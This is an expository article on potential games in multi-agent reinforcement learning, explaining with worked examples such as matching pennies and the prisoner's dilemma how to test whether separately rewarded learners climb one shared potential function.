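# Potential games in multi-agent reinforcement learning: how to tell whether separately rewarded learners are climbing one shared function

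## Separate learners, returns and the idea of a potential

A potential game has a single function, the potential, that changes by exactly as much as a player's payoff whenever that player alone changes its behaviour. The players can have very different payoffs, and none of them needs to know the function. Game theorists have worked with such functions since the 1970s. The idea is now also important in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several programs learn in one environment, each from its own rewards. Applications include wireless networks, road traffic and energy markets. If the rewards form a potential game, each program's attempts to increase its own reward also push the potential up, so known results about maximising a function apply. Without a potential, the programs may keep adjusting to one another and never settle.

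### Agents, returns and gradients

An *agent* in reinforcement learning is a program that repeatedly observes the *state* of its environment, chooses an *action* and receives a numerical *reward*. The standard model for several agents is the *Markov game*, or stochastic game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. At each step t, all agents act at once. Agent i receives a reward r_{i,t} that may depend on the state and on all agents' actions, and the probabilities of the possible next states depend on the same things. In a warehouse with two robots, for example, the state is the positions of the robots and parcels, an action is a move, and each robot earns a reward for every parcel it delivers. A robot that blocks an aisle prevents the other from making a delivery now and changes the states that both will face later.

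An agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions from what it observes. Policies are usually random, so π_i(a | s) is the probability that agent i takes action a in state s. The policy's parameters, a list of numbers θ_i, determine these probabilities. The list can be a table of the probabilities themselves in a small problem, or the weights of a neural network in a large one. We write θ for the parameters of all agents and θ_-i for those of every agent except i.

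Each agent tries to raise its *return*, the expected discounted sum of its own rewards:

J_i(θ) = E[ r_{i,0} + γ r_{i,1} + γ² r_{i,2} + … ]

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 10. γ can also represent the probability that the game continues for another step, as it does in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* (Leonardos, Overman and colleagues, 2021). The return is a function of all of θ because agent i's rewards depend on what the other agents do.

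The *policy gradient* is the derivative of J_i with respect to agent i's own parameters. It points in the direction in which a small change in those parameters raises the return fastest. Agent i repeatedly takes a step of size η in that direction, θ_i ← θ_i + η ∇_{θ_i} J_i(θ). It does not need a formula for J_i, because the policy gradient theorem, which Ding (2026) sets out in *Reinforcement Learning*, expresses the gradient as an average over the states and actions the agent actually meets. Each term is the derivative of log π_i(a | s) multiplied by the return the agent can expect after taking a in s. In practice the agent plays for a while, adds up its rewards and shifts its parameters so that the actions that led to high totals become more probable.

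When all agents do this at the same time, each from its own rewards, actions and view of the state, the procedure is called *independent policy gradient*. It requires no messages between agents and no central computer. Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar (2026), in *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games*, point out that bandwidth, delay or privacy can make central coordination difficult or impossible in large systems. But each agent treats the others as part of its environment, and because they are learning too, that environment keeps changing. Etesami (2026), in *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games*, treats this as the central difficulty.

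Learning is usually judged by whether it reaches a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of policies in which no agent can raise its return by changing only its own policy. An equilibrium can be bad for every agent, as the prisoner's dilemma will show, and learning may not converge at all.

### Matching pennies

Two players each show a coin. If the coins match, player 1 wins a point from player 2; if they differ, player 2 wins a point from player 1. There is one state and one step, so the return is just the expected payoff. Let p be the probability that player 1 shows heads and q the probability that player 2 does. Then

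J_1 = (2p − 1)(2q − 1), J_2 = −J_1.

The only equilibrium is p = q = 1/2. The two gradients are ∂J_1/∂p = 2(2q − 1) and ∂J_2/∂q = −2(2p − 1). The first is player 1's average payoff from showing heads minus its average payoff from showing tails, which it can estimate from its own wins and losses.

Suppose both players start by favouring heads. Player 1 gains by showing heads more often and player 2 by showing heads less often, so p rises while q falls. Once q drops below one half, player 1's gradient changes sign and p starts to fall too. Once p drops below one half, player 2 does better with heads again, so q rises. When q passes one half, p starts to rise as well, and eventually both players favour heads again.

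The circle is exact when the steps are very small. With x = p − 1/2 and y = q − 1/2, the learning rule becomes dx/dt = 4y and dy/dt = −4x, so the squared distance from the equilibrium, x² + y², changes at the rate 2x·4y − 2y·4x = 0. Play therefore stays at a constant distance from the equilibrium. *Differentiable Game Mechanics* (Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2019) studies the same motion in a simpler game with losses xy and −xy, and compares the conserved quantity to the total energy of a mechanical system. With a finite step size η, each simultaneous update multiplies x² + y² by 1 + 16η². A step size of 0.05 adds 4 per cent every time, and the pair spirals outwards until a probability reaches 0 or 1. *Agentic Markets* (2025), a survey of learning algorithms in markets, plots such a spiral.

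*Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in General-Sum Games* (Singh, Kearns and Mansour, 2013) proves that when two players with two actions each follow their gradients in very small steps, their average payoffs over time approach those of some Nash equilibrium, whether or not their policies converge. In matching pennies, both averages approach zero. The result covers only this small class of games, though, and a good average over time doesn't guarantee that a policy performs well at any given moment. In matching pennies, a player at p = 0.9 loses 0.8 points a round on average to an opponent who always shows tails.

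Learning rules other than plain gradient ascent can also fail to converge. Legacci, Mertikopoulos and Pradelski (2024), in *A geometric decomposition of finite games*, review the behaviour of exponential weights, a popular rule that plays each action with a probability that grows exponentially with its past payoff. In zero-sum games like matching pennies, the standard version diverges, and its idealised continuous-time form repeatedly returns close to its starting point.

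The payoffs cause this. When both coins are on heads, player 2 can gain 2 points by switching to tails, going from −1 to +1. Player 1 then gains 2 by switching to tails, player 2 gains 2 by returning to heads, and player 1 gains 2 by doing the same. Both coins are now back on heads. A single function that tracked these gains would have to be 8 higher than at the start for the same outcome, so no such function exists.

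A learner that follows the gradient of one fixed function cannot cycle like this, because every small step raises the function and returning to the starting point would mean lowering it again. With several learners there are several functions, and Letcher and colleagues see no reason in general why the players' gradients, joined into one vector, should be the gradient of any single function. According to *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games* (2018), gradient-based learning outside potential games can end in cycles or even chaos.

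### The prisoner's dilemma and its potential

The prisoner's dilemma has a potential, even though its players are not partners. Two agents each choose to cooperate or defect. Both receive 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 5 and the cooperator 0.

| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Payoff to 1 | Payoff to 2 | Sum | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cooperates | cooperates | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
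| cooperates | defects | 0 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| defects | cooperates | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| defects | defects | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

We can check the last column by switching one agent's action at a time. An agent that switches from cooperating to defecting against a cooperator gains 5 − 3 = 2, and the potential rises from 0 to 2. Against a defector it gains 1 − 0 = 1, and the potential rises from 2 to 3. The game is symmetric, so the same two comparisons hold for the other agent, which completes the check. Only differences in the potential matter, so adding 10 to every entry in the column would give an equally good potential.

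The match survives when the agents randomise. Let p and q now be the probabilities that agents 1 and 2 cooperate. Averaging over the four outcomes gives

J_1 = 1 − p + 4q − pq, Φ = 3 − p − q − pq.

J_1 and Φ have the same derivative with respect to p, −1 − q, so agent 1 takes the same step whether it follows the gradient of its own return or the gradient of Φ. The difference J_1 − Φ = 5q − 2 does not contain p. It is agent 1's *residual term*, U_1, the part of its return that its own policy cannot affect. Agent 2's residual term is 5p − 2. The rest of the subject depends on every return splitting in this way, into a shared function and a part that the agent does not control.

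The derivative −1 − q is at most −1, so p falls whatever agent 2 does, and q falls for the same reason. For these payoffs, *Agentic Markets* proves that gradient ascent with small enough steps ends at mutual defection from every starting point. Φ reaches its maximum, 3, at mutual defection. A maximum of the potential is always a Nash equilibrium, because any change by one agent that raised its return would also raise Φ, which is impossible at a maximum.

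Full defection is also the worst outcome in the table for the two agents together. From full cooperation to full defection, the potential climbs from 0 to 3 while the sum of the payoffs drops from 6 to 2. Researchers often describe potential games as games with aligned incentives, and Leonardos and colleagues call them "perfectly aligned". This is accurate only in the narrow sense that the potential and each agent's return respond in the same way to that agent's *own* changes. Agent 1's return rises with agent 2's cooperation at the rate 4 − p, whereas Φ falls with it at the rate 1 + p. The two slopes differ by 5, which is the slope of the residual term 5q − 2. This term contains all the benefit to agent 1 of agent 2's cooperation that Φ leaves out, and it does not affect agent 1's gradient because it does not depend on agent 1's policy.

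If all agents receive identical rewards, their shared return is itself a potential and every residual term can be zero. The potential then coincides with the common good, but it need not in other potential games.

### From congestion games to learning agents

The first games of this kind to attract attention were about crowding. In 1973 the economist Robert Rosenthal studied what later authors call congestion games, in which each player chooses among shared resources, such as roads, and the cost of a resource depends only on how many players use it. Rosenthal showed that these games always have an equilibrium in which nobody needs to randomise. His proof uses a sum that includes, for each road, the cost one driver would face on it, the cost two would face, and so on up to the number of drivers actually there. A driver who switches roads removes the last term for the old road and adds one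 new term for the new road. Those terms are the driver's old and new costs, so the sum changes by what the driver saves or loses. Because drivers want lower costs, the sum becomes a potential when its sign is reversed.

Rosenthal's sum does not measure the common good either. Suppose a road takes 2 minutes with one car on it, 4 with two and 6 with three. Three cars contribute 2 + 4 + 6 = 12 to the sum, but their drivers spend 18 minutes in total. If one driver leaves, the sum drops by 6, the number of minutes that driver was spending on the road. The drivers' total drops by 10, because the other two also get through faster.

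Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley turned the device into a general theory in their 1996 article *Potential Games*, which defined and named the class. Legacci and colleagues write that the class became popular partly because its games have equilibria without randomisation, play does not cycle when players take turns choosing their best reply, and standard learning rules converge.

Researchers in multi-agent learning had good reason to want such a class, because learning is hard in general games. Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proved that no learning rule in which players adjust without regard to one another's payoffs reaches a Nash equilibrium in all games from every start. Computing a Nash equilibrium is hard in general even for a central computer. Yorulmaz and colleagues prove a similar limit for a weaker target, the coarse correlated equilibrium, in which a shared random signal may coordinate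 the players and none of them gains by deciding beforehand to ignore it. Under a standard assumption about the hardness of such problems, independent learners in general discounted Markov games cannot compute accurate approximations of it in polynomial time. Their own algorithm takes somewhat longer than polynomial time but far less than exponential time.

A potential removes much of this difficulty. Finding an equilibrium becomes finding a high point of one function, Φ, and agents can do this together without communicating, because each agent's gradient is its component of the gradient of Φ. An observer who knows Φ can also track progress by watching it rise. Letcher and colleagues write that without a single objective "there is no way to measure progress". In matching pennies, for example, a rise in one player's score means only that the other player is due to respond.

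A four-row table was enough to check for a potential in the prisoner's dilemma above, which has one step and no states. Markov games are harder to check because an agent's action also moves the state, and the other agents' policies respond to the state. A change in one policy therefore alters the other agents' actions even if their policies stay the same. Leonardos and colleagues call a Markov game a *Markov potential game* if the returns, from every starting state, have a potential in the same sense. They show that agents that each follow their own policy gradient then get close to a Nash equilibrium. They also construct games in which the rewards in every state have a potential but the returns do not.

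## The condition and its equivalent forms

A potential shows up in four equivalent ways, provided the returns are smooth and the set of allowed parameters has a suitable shape:

- **Equal changes.** There is a function Φ such that, whenever agent i alone moves from θ_i to θ_i′, J_i(θ_i′, θ_-i) − J_i(θ_i, θ_-i) = Φ(θ_i′, θ_-i) − Φ(θ_i, θ_-i).
- **Separability.** There are functions Φ and U_i such that J_i(θ) = Φ(θ) + U_i(θ_-i) for every agent i.
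- **Gradient identity.** There is a function Φ such that ∇_{θ_i} J_i(θ) = ∇_{θ_i} Φ(θ) for every agent i.
- **Symmetry test.** For every pair of agents and at every θ, ∂²J_i/∂θ_i∂θ_j = ∂²J_j/∂θ_i∂θ_j.

We already saw equal changes, separability and the gradient identity in the prisoner's dilemma. The symmetry test is new, and it doesn't involve Φ, so we can apply it to the returns without first guessing a potential.

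### From equal changes to the symmetry test

If Φ satisfies equal changes, then J_i − Φ has the same value before and after any move by agent i alone. It therefore depends only on the other agents' parameters and can be written as U_i(θ_-i), which is separability. Conversely, if J_i = Φ + U_i(θ_-i), then subtracting this equation at θ_i from the same equation at θ_i′, with θ_-i fixed, cancels U_i and leaves equal changes.

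This argument uses no derivatives, so it works for policies from a finite list or for neural networks that are not differentiable everywhere. Guo and Zhang (2023), in *Towards An Analytical Framework for Dynamic Potential Games*, prove the result for any state dynamics and any class of policies, in discrete or continuous time. A potential is also unique up to a constant. If Φ and Φ′ both match every agent's changes, Φ − Φ′ stays the same whenever one agent changes its policy. Any θ can be reached from any other by changing one agent at a time, so Φ − Φ′ is constant.

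If the functions are differentiable, separability implies the gradient identity because U_i does not depend on θ_i. Conversely, integrating both gradients along a path from θ_i to θ_i′, with θ_-i fixed, shows that the agent's objective and Φ change by the same amount. This argument requires a path within the agent's parameter set. If the agent can only choose parameters from two separate intervals, the gradients do not determine how much Φ changes across the gap.

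The symmetry test comes from differentiating the gradient identities once more. Differentiating agent i's identity with respect to θ_j shows that the mixed second derivative of J_i equals that of Φ. Differentiating agent j's identity with respect to θ_i shows the same for J_j. When the second derivatives are continuous, the order of differentiation doesn't matter, so the mixed derivatives of J_i and J_j are equal. If agents have many parameters, each mixed derivative is a matrix with a row for every parameter of agent i and a column for every parameter of agent j.

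In the prisoner's dilemma, J_1 = 1 − p + 4q − pq and, by symmetry, J_2 = 1 − q + 4p − pq. Both mixed derivatives are −1, so the game satisfies the condition. In matching pennies, J_1 = (2p − 1)(2q − 1) and J_2 = −J_1. The mixed derivatives are 4 and −4, so the game does not satisfy the condition.

With two agents, the test is met when J_1 − J_2 is a function of θ_1 plus a function of θ_2, because the mixed derivative of the difference then vanishes. The prisoner's dilemma meets it, since J_1 − J_2 = 5q − 5p. Matching pennies does not, because J_1 − J_2 = 2(2p − 1)(2q − 1) contains a pq term.

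### Building the potential from the gradients

It remains to show that a game that passes the symmetry test has a potential. Choose any reference point z and define

Φ(θ) = ∫₀¹ Σ_j ∇_{θ_j} J_j(z + r(θ − z)) · (θ_j − z_j) dr.

This is a line integral. All agents move together in a straight line from z to θ, and at each point along the way we add up each agent's own gradient times its own movement.

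To check that Φ has the right gradients, join all the agents' gradients into one vector g, with one component g_k per parameter, and write d = θ − z. Differentiating the integral with respect to θ_k gives

∂Φ/∂θ_k = ∫₀¹ [ g_k(z + rd) + r Σ_l (∂g_l/∂θ_k)(z + rd) d_l ] dr.

The symmetry test lets us replace ∂g_l/∂θ_k by ∂g_k/∂θ_l when the two parameters belong to different agents. When they belong to the same agent, both are second derivatives of that agent's return, so they are already equal. After the swap, the sum is the rate at which g_k changes as r grows. The integrand is therefore the derivative of r·g_k(z + rd) with respect to r, and the integral equals g_k(θ). This is the gradient identity, so the four forms are equivalent.

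In the prisoner's dilemma the agents' gradients are −1 − q and −1 − p. Starting from full defection, z = (0, 0), the formula gives

Φ(p, q) = ∫₀¹ [(−1 − rq)p + (−1 − rp)q] dr = −p − q − pq,

which is the potential from the table of payoffs, less the constant 3.

The formula returns a function even when no potential exists. In matching pennies, again with x = p − 1/2 and y = q − 1/2, the players' gradients are 4y and −4x. The two terms of the integrand, 4ry·x and −4rx·y, cancel, so the integral is 0 everywhere. Its gradient is therefore also zero, which doesn't match the players' gradients, so it is not a potential. The integral gives a potential only if the game passes the symmetry test.

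The gap between the mixed derivatives, 4 − (−4) = 8, also determines how much the agents gain by moving around a loop. Let two agents take turns moving around the edges of a rectangle in the (p, q) plane, and add up what each mover gains. By Green's theorem, the total is, up to sign, the integral of the gap over the rectangle. The full square of policies has area 1, so the total is 8, the same 8 points that the two players gained in going once around the four outcomes. *Gradient play in stochastic games* (Zhang, Ren and Li, 2022) carries a version of this check over from one-shot games. In a Markov potential game, the movers' gains add up to zero around every closed path on which one agent moves at a time. This check requires no derivatives. The paper also calls the joined gradient g "conservative", a term from physics, when it is the gradient of one function.

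### Where the allowed parameters matter

The straight line from z to θ must stay inside the set of allowed parameters, which it always does if the set is convex, as with tables of probabilities and unrestricted network weights. The textbook theorem requires only a connected set without holes. Holes in one agent's own set don't matter here, as long as that set is connected and the agents choose their parameters independently. Any loop can then be deformed into loops on which one agent moves alone, and that agent's total gain is zero when it returns to its starting point.

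When a joint rule forbids some combinations of actions, a game can pass the derivative test without having a potential. Let agent 1 choose a number x and agent 2 a number y, and let a safety rule exclude every pair in which both lie strictly between −1 and 1. Take a smooth function s that rises from 0 at −1 to 1 at +1 and is flat outside that range. Agent 1 always receives 0. Agent 2 receives s(y) to the right of the forbidden square, s(x) above it, and 0 to the left and below. All mixed derivatives are zero, so the game passes the test. But agent 2 gains 1 by moving from bottom to top on the right and loses nothing by moving back down on the left. Agent 1's moves along the top and bottom don't change its own reward. The gains around the square therefore add up to 1 rather than 0, so there is no potential.

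Redundant parameters can make a potential game appear to fail the mixed-derivative condition. Suppose we describe each prisoner by the probabilities of cooperating and defecting, p_C and p_D for agent 1 and q_C and q_D for agent 2. Then J_1 = 3p_C q_C + 5p_D q_C + p_D q_D and J_2 = 3p_C q_C + 5p_C q_D + p_D q_D. The mixed derivative in p_C and q_D is 0 for J_1 and 5 for J_2. But neither agent can make the change this derivative describes, because p_C cannot rise unless p_D falls, and q_D cannot rise unless q_C falls. If both agents instead shift probability from defecting to cooperating, the mixed derivatives are equal, with 3 − 0 − 5 + 1 = −1 for J_1 and 3 − 5 − 0 + 1 = −1 for J_2.

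### Changing the parameters

Each agent can reparameterize its own policy without changing whether the game is a potential game. If θ_i is a smooth function of new parameters ψ_i alone, changing ψ_i changes only agent i's policy, so the change in Φ still equals the change in agent i's return. In the symmetry test, the chain rule multiplies both agents' mixed derivatives by the same factors, so equal derivatives stay equal. For example, if each prisoner sets its probability through the logistic function, p = 1/(1 + e^(−a)) and q = 1/(1 + e^(−b)), both mixed derivatives become −p(1 − p)q(1 − q). If the new parameters cannot express some policies, passing the test establishes the property only for the policies they can express.

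Adding any function of the other agents' policies to J_i also leaves the potential unchanged, since it changes only U_i. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) connects this to baselines, which reinforcement learning algorithms commonly subtract from an agent's estimated return to reduce noise. A baseline that doesn't depend on the agent's own action leaves the average policy gradient unchanged, and the paper treats this as the policy-gradient counterpart of changing a game's payoffs without changing its potential.

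Sharing parameters is different, because no agent can then change its policy alone. Suppose both prisoners use one parameter ω, so that p = q = ω. Agent 1's return becomes 1 + 3ω − ω². Its slope, 3 − 2ω, is positive, so a learner that follows it ends at full cooperation. The potential becomes 3 − 2ω − ω², and a learner that follows it ends at full defection because the slope, −2 − 2ω, is negative. The slopes differ by 5 because agent 1's parameter now also changes q, and with it the residual term 5q.

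A trainer can still climb Φ with a shared network by computing each agent's gradient with respect to its own use of the network and adding these gradients. In the example this gives (−1 − ω) + (−1 − ω) = −2 − 2ω, the slope of the potential. In *Markov Potential Game and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Yan and Liu (2026) train one network for nine vehicles at a highway merge. They designed the rewards and know Φ, so they follow its gradient in the shared weights directly. However, the convergence theorem they cite concerns agents with separate parameters. Their procedure looks for a high point of Φ among the policies that one network can express, and the theorem does not rule out that a single vehicle could do better with its own network.

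### Weighted and ordinal potentials

Whether returns exactly match a potential depends on the units of reward. If we pay agent 2 in the prisoner's dilemma in cents while agent 1 still receives dollars, the mixed derivatives become −1 and −100, so the game no longer has an exact potential, although neither agent's incentives have changed. A *weighted* potential allows for different units. Leonardos and colleagues require the change in Φ to equal w_i times the change in agent i's return, for some fixed positive w_i. Weights of 1 and 1/100 work in the example. *Ordinal Potentials in Smooth Games* (Ewerhart, 2017) follows the older convention of multiplying the change in the potential instead, so its weights are the reciprocals of those in Leonardos and colleagues' paper.

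With the convention of Leonardos and colleagues, the gradient identity becomes ∇_{θ_i} Φ = w_i ∇_{θ_i} J_i. An agent that follows its own return with step size η therefore climbs Φ with step size η/w_i, so all agents still move uphill, but at different speeds. The symmetry test becomes w_i ∂²J_i/∂θ_i∂θ_j = w_j ∂²J_j/∂θ_i∂θ_j, with the same weights at every θ. Matching pennies fails this test too, because 4w_1 = −4w_2 has no solution with positive weights.

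Three agents have to satisfy an extra constraint. Suppose each agent i has one parameter θ_i, and write a_ij for ∂²J_i/∂θ_i∂θ_j. The three pairs require w_1a_12 = w_2a_21, w_2a_23 = w_3a_32 and w_3a_31 = w_1a_13. Multiplying these equations cancels the weights and gives a_12 a_23 a_31 = a_21 a_32 a_13. A game can satisfy the condition for each pair separately, with different weights for each pair, and still violate this equation.

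An *ordinal* potential must rise exactly when the deviating agent's return rises, but not necessarily by the same amount. Ewerhart gives an example with two players who choose numbers x_1 and x_2 and have payoffs −(x_1 + x_2)² and −(x_1 + x_2)⁶. Both payoffs are highest when the sum is zero, and −(x_1 + x_2)² is an ordinal potential. When the sum is 0.1, player 1's gradient is −0.2 and player 2's is −0.00006, while the potential has slope −0.2 in both directions. Player 2's gradient has the same sign as the potential's slope but a different size, and the ratio between them changes with the sum.

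Where an ordinal potential Φ is differentiable and agent i's gradient is not zero, ∇_{θ_i} Φ generally equals ∇_{θ_i} J_i only up to a nonnegative factor that varies with θ. If all agents take a small step along their own gradients, they still cannot lower Φ to first order, but one agent may barely move while another moves quickly. Φ may also have no gradient, since Mark Voorneveld showed in 1997 that a game with continuous payoffs can have an ordinal potential but no continuous one.

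Ordinal potentials are also harder to test for. Monderer and Shapley wrote in 1996 that they knew of no useful derivative test, but Ewerhart gives a partial one. If a game has an ordinal potential, then at any equilibrium in the interior of the strategy sets where no mixed derivative is zero, there must be positive weights that balance the mixed derivatives as in the weighted test. The weights can differ between equilibria. The proof moves the players around a tiny loop near the equilibrium. If no such weights exist, there is a loop on which every move raises the mover's payoff, so an ordinal potential would have to rise all the way around it, which is impossible. Matching pennies therefore has no ordinal potential either, since its mixed derivatives are 4 and −4 at its only equilibrium. The test doesn't apply when a mixed derivative is zero. In Ewerhart's example, the derivatives are −2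 and 0 at equilibrium, so no positive weights balance them, but the game does have an ordinal potential. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, so a game that passes the test may still lack an ordinal potential.

### What different papers call a Markov potential game

In a Markov game, returns depend on the starting state, and papers differ on which starting states they cover and what form the potential must take.

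| Work | Starts covered | Form of the potential |
|---|---|---|
| Leonardos and colleagues | every state | any function of the policies |
| Guo and Zhang, "closed-loop potential game" | one chosen state | any function of the policies |
| Guo and Zhang, "Markov potential game" | every state | any function of the policies |
| Zhang and colleagues; Yan and Liu | every state | discounted sum of a per-step function φ(s, a) |

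Whether a game has a potential can depend on the starting state. Suppose agents play one round of matching pennies and then move to a state where they play the prisoner's dilemma forever, with policies that depend only on the state. The returns have a potential from the prisoner's dilemma state but not from the opening state, so the game is a closed-loop potential game when play starts in the former, but it is not a Markov potential game. *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (2026) uses an intermediate version, with returns averaged over a fixed distribution of starting states. If a game has a potential from every state, averaging those potentials over the same distribution gives a potential for the averaged returns. The averaged version is enough to give the gradient identity when training always draws its starting states from that distribution.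 It guarantees less about the result, because Guo and Zhang's closed-loop equilibrium can depend on the starting state, while their Markov equilibrium must hold from every state.

Zhang and colleagues call their per-step requirement "slightly stronger" than the definition of Leonardos and colleagues. Most of their results, including convergence to equilibrium, hold without it. They need it to prove that strict equilibria, where any deviation lowers the deviating agent's return, are strict local maxima of the potential, and that equilibria in which every action has positive probability are saddle points. Their φ does not have to be a potential for the rewards in each state, but it must add up to the right differences over a whole run of play. The 2026 work on partially observable games instead assumes a potential for the rewards at every step, which is easier to check. This yields a potential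 for the returns only because no agent's actions affect any part of the state but its own.

Papers can also differ in how they treat randomised policies. *Private Markovian Equilibrium in Stackelberg Markov Games for Smart Grid Demand Response* (2025) gives separate definitions for deterministic and for general policies. The two definitions are equivalent in a one-shot game, because the payoff of a randomised policy is an average of deterministic payoffs and we can average the potential in the same way. They are also equivalent in a game of fixed length whose policies may depend on the step, since each decision comes up at most once. They can differ when one policy applies at every step of an endless game.

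Suppose two agents choose at each step to stay or quit, and the game continues only if both stay. Agent 2 always receives 0. Agent 1 receives 0.1 if both stay, 1 if it quits while agent 2 stays, and 0 if agent 2 quits. With γ = 0.9 and an agent 2 that always stays, agent 1 earns 1 by quitting at once and 0.1 × 10 = 1 by staying forever. If agent 2 quits, agent 1 earns 0 either way. Agent 1's choice therefore never affects its return when both policies are deterministic, so a constant function is a potential for those policies. Now let agent 2 toss a coin at every step. Agent 1 earns an average of 0.5 by quitting at once and 0.05/(1 − 0.45), about 0.09, by staying. Switching from staying to quitting thus gains agent 1 about 0.41 when agent 2 randomises and nothing when agent 2 always stays. No potential can match both gains, because agent 2's return is always 0 and so the potential cannot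 change with agent 2's policy.

### Policies that are arbitrary functions

The derivative forms so far assume that a finite list of numbers describes each policy. But in a game with continuous states, a policy may be any function from states to actions. Guo and Zhang point out that such a set of policies may have no natural measure of distance, which the usual definition of a derivative needs. Randomised policies are also a problem because the sum of two probability distributions is not a probability distribution.

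Their solution is to differentiate only along the line between two policies. The line from agent i's current policy π_i to an alternative π_i′ consists of the blends π_i + ε(π_i′ − π_i), with ε between 0 and 1. For randomised policies, this means choosing in each state from π_i with probability 1 − ε and from π_i′ with probability ε. The *linear derivative* is the rate at which a return changes as ε increases from zero, and it must depend linearly on the direction π_i′ − π_i. Differentiating again in a direction for agent j gives a mixed second derivative. Because each direction leads from one valid policy to another, this avoids the false failure that came from treating p_C and p_D as independent.

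Guo and Zhang then prove a symmetric-Jacobian theorem, where the Jacobian is the table of all these second derivatives. The theorem applies when the set of joint policies is convex and, for a given starting state, the second derivatives exist, are bounded along the relevant lines and vary continuously. The game then has a potential from that start if agent i's mixed derivative equals agent j's for every pair of agents and every choice of directions. The same line integral gives the potential, with linear derivatives in place of gradients. If all these conditions hold for every starting state, the game is a Markov potential game. Guo and Zhang's agents minimise costs and ours maximise returns, which only reverses signs.

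The decomposition into Φ and U_i is necessary and sufficient for a potential and requires no smoothness, but it is little help in finding Φ. A symmetric Jacobian gives a way to construct Φ, but it is only a sufficient condition, and a game whose returns lack the required derivatives can still have a potential. For example, a game with identical rewards has a potential however irregular the common return is.

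The integral can also be hard to use, because its value at one set of policies depends on the derivatives of every agent's return at all the policies on the line back to z. In a dynamic game, each of those derivatives reflects how a change of policy alters the whole future path of the state. *Markov Population Potential Game* (Liu, Zhang and Yao, 2026), a paper on traffic models, describes the lack of a convenient closed form as a limitation of this approach and adds that general Markov games typically have no potential. When the mixed derivatives differ, the integral can still be useful as an approximation, and *An α-Potential Game Approach to N-Player Stochastic Linear-Quadratic Differential Games* (2026) bounds its error by the size of the difference.

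Guo and Zhang also observe that a game must meet stricter requirements as the class of policies grows. With each added policy, Φ has to match one more deviation, and it has to match every deviation against one more way the other agents can behave.

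## Choosing which policies the test covers

Whether a game has a potential depends on its rewards, its transitions and the *policy class*, the set of policies that agents may use. The prisoner's dilemma has a potential when each agent only picks a probability of cooperating, but not once an agent can respond to what the other did.

A game that passes the test for one policy class also passes for every narrower one, because a larger class sets stricter requirements. A game that fails for one class therefore fails for every class that contains it. Equilibrium also depends on the class. *An α-Potential Game Approach to N-Player Stochastic Linear-Quadratic Differential Games* defines equilibrium by comparing a player's policy only with alternatives from the same class, so a player at such an equilibrium might still gain by switching to a policy outside the class.

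### Two routes into the residual term

Suppose the rewards in every state have a potential φ. Agent i's reward is then

r_i = φ(s, a) + u_i(s, a_-i),

where a_-i are the other agents' actions. The leftover u_i does not depend on agent i's current action. Summing over a run of play gives

J_i(θ) = E[ Σ_t γ^t φ(s_t, a_t) ] + D_i(θ), with D_i(θ) = E[ Σ_t γ^t u_i(s_t, a_{-i,t}) ].

If D_i did not depend on agent i's policy, it would be the residual term U_i, and the discounted sum of φ would be a potential. But agent i's current action can affect u_i later, either by changing the state, which u_i depends on, or by causing the other agents to react, which changes a_-i.

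The discounted sum of φ is the same for all agents, so it cancels when we compare their mixed derivatives. The game therefore passes exactly when

∂²(D_i − D_j)/∂θ_i∂θ_j = 0

for every pair of agents and at every θ. D_i may still depend on agent i's policy in a game that passes, for example if D_i and D_j are equal.

The state route can cause a failure even when neither agent reacts to the other. Suppose two robots cannot observe each other. Robot 1 drives to a loading bay in round 1 with probability p, and robot 2 sends a parcel there in round 2 with probability q. Robot 1 earns 1 if it is at the bay when the parcel arrives, and robot 2 earns nothing. Neither robot's current action affects its own current reward, so a constant φ is a potential for the rewards in every state. Without discounting, J_1 = pq and J_2 = 0. Their mixed derivatives are 1 and 0, so the game fails the test. It would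 pass if robot 2 earned the same reward as robot 1.

Narrowing the policy class does nothing about this route, because robot 1 can drive to the bay whatever the robots observe. It does affect the reaction route:

| What the other agents' policies depend on | When agent i's actions can change theirs |
|---|---|
| Time only (open loop) | Never |
| Their own part of the state | Only if agent i can move that part |
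| The shared state | Whenever agent i can move the state |
| Agent i's past actions | From the second round on |
| Agent i's current action | Within a single round |

### The prisoner's dilemma played twice

Let two agents play the prisoner's dilemma twice, with the same payoffs as before and no discounting. Agent 1 cooperates with probability p in round 1 and p₂ in round 2. Agent 2 cooperates with probability q in round 1. In round 2, it cooperates with probability u if agent 1 cooperated in round 1 and with probability v if agent 1 defected. Its overall probability of cooperating in round 2 is Q = pu + (1 − p)v, and the expected payoffs in that round are

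1 − p₂ + (4 − p₂)Q for agent 1 and 1 + 4p₂ − (1 + p₂)Q for agent 2.

The payoffs from round 1 do not contain u, and the mixed derivative of Q in p and u is 1. Therefore

∂²J_1/∂p∂u = 4 − p₂ and ∂²J_2/∂p∂u = −(1 + p₂).

The gap is 5 for every choice of policies. If agent 2 could not react, u and v would be a single number, Q would no longer depend on p, and the game would pass the test.

The 5 is the slope of agent 1's residual term, 5q − 2, in the one-round game. In round 2 of the longer game, Q replaces q, and Q contains p.

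We can also see this by comparing payoffs round by round. Agent 1 earns 5 more than agent 2 if only agent 2 cooperates, 5 less if only agent 1 cooperates, and the two earn the same otherwise. So for any number of rounds and any policies, J_1 − J_2 is 5 times the result of taking agent 2's expected number of cooperations minus agent 1's. Without reactions, each agent's count depends only on its own policy, so the mixed derivative of the difference is zero, but with reactions, agent 2's count depends on both policies.

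When q, p₂ and v are 0, the returns are J_1 = 2 − p + 4pu and J_2 = 2 + 4p − pu. Suppose the agents start at p = u = 0. Agent 2 can raise u to 1, committing to reward cooperation, without changing its own return, because agent 1 is defecting. Agent 1 then gains 3 by cooperating in round 1. Agent 2 gains 1 by lowering u back to 0, and agent 1 gains 1 by defecting again. The policies are back where they started, and the movers have gained 5 in total. No move lowered the mover's return and three raised it, so the game does not even have an ordinal potential.

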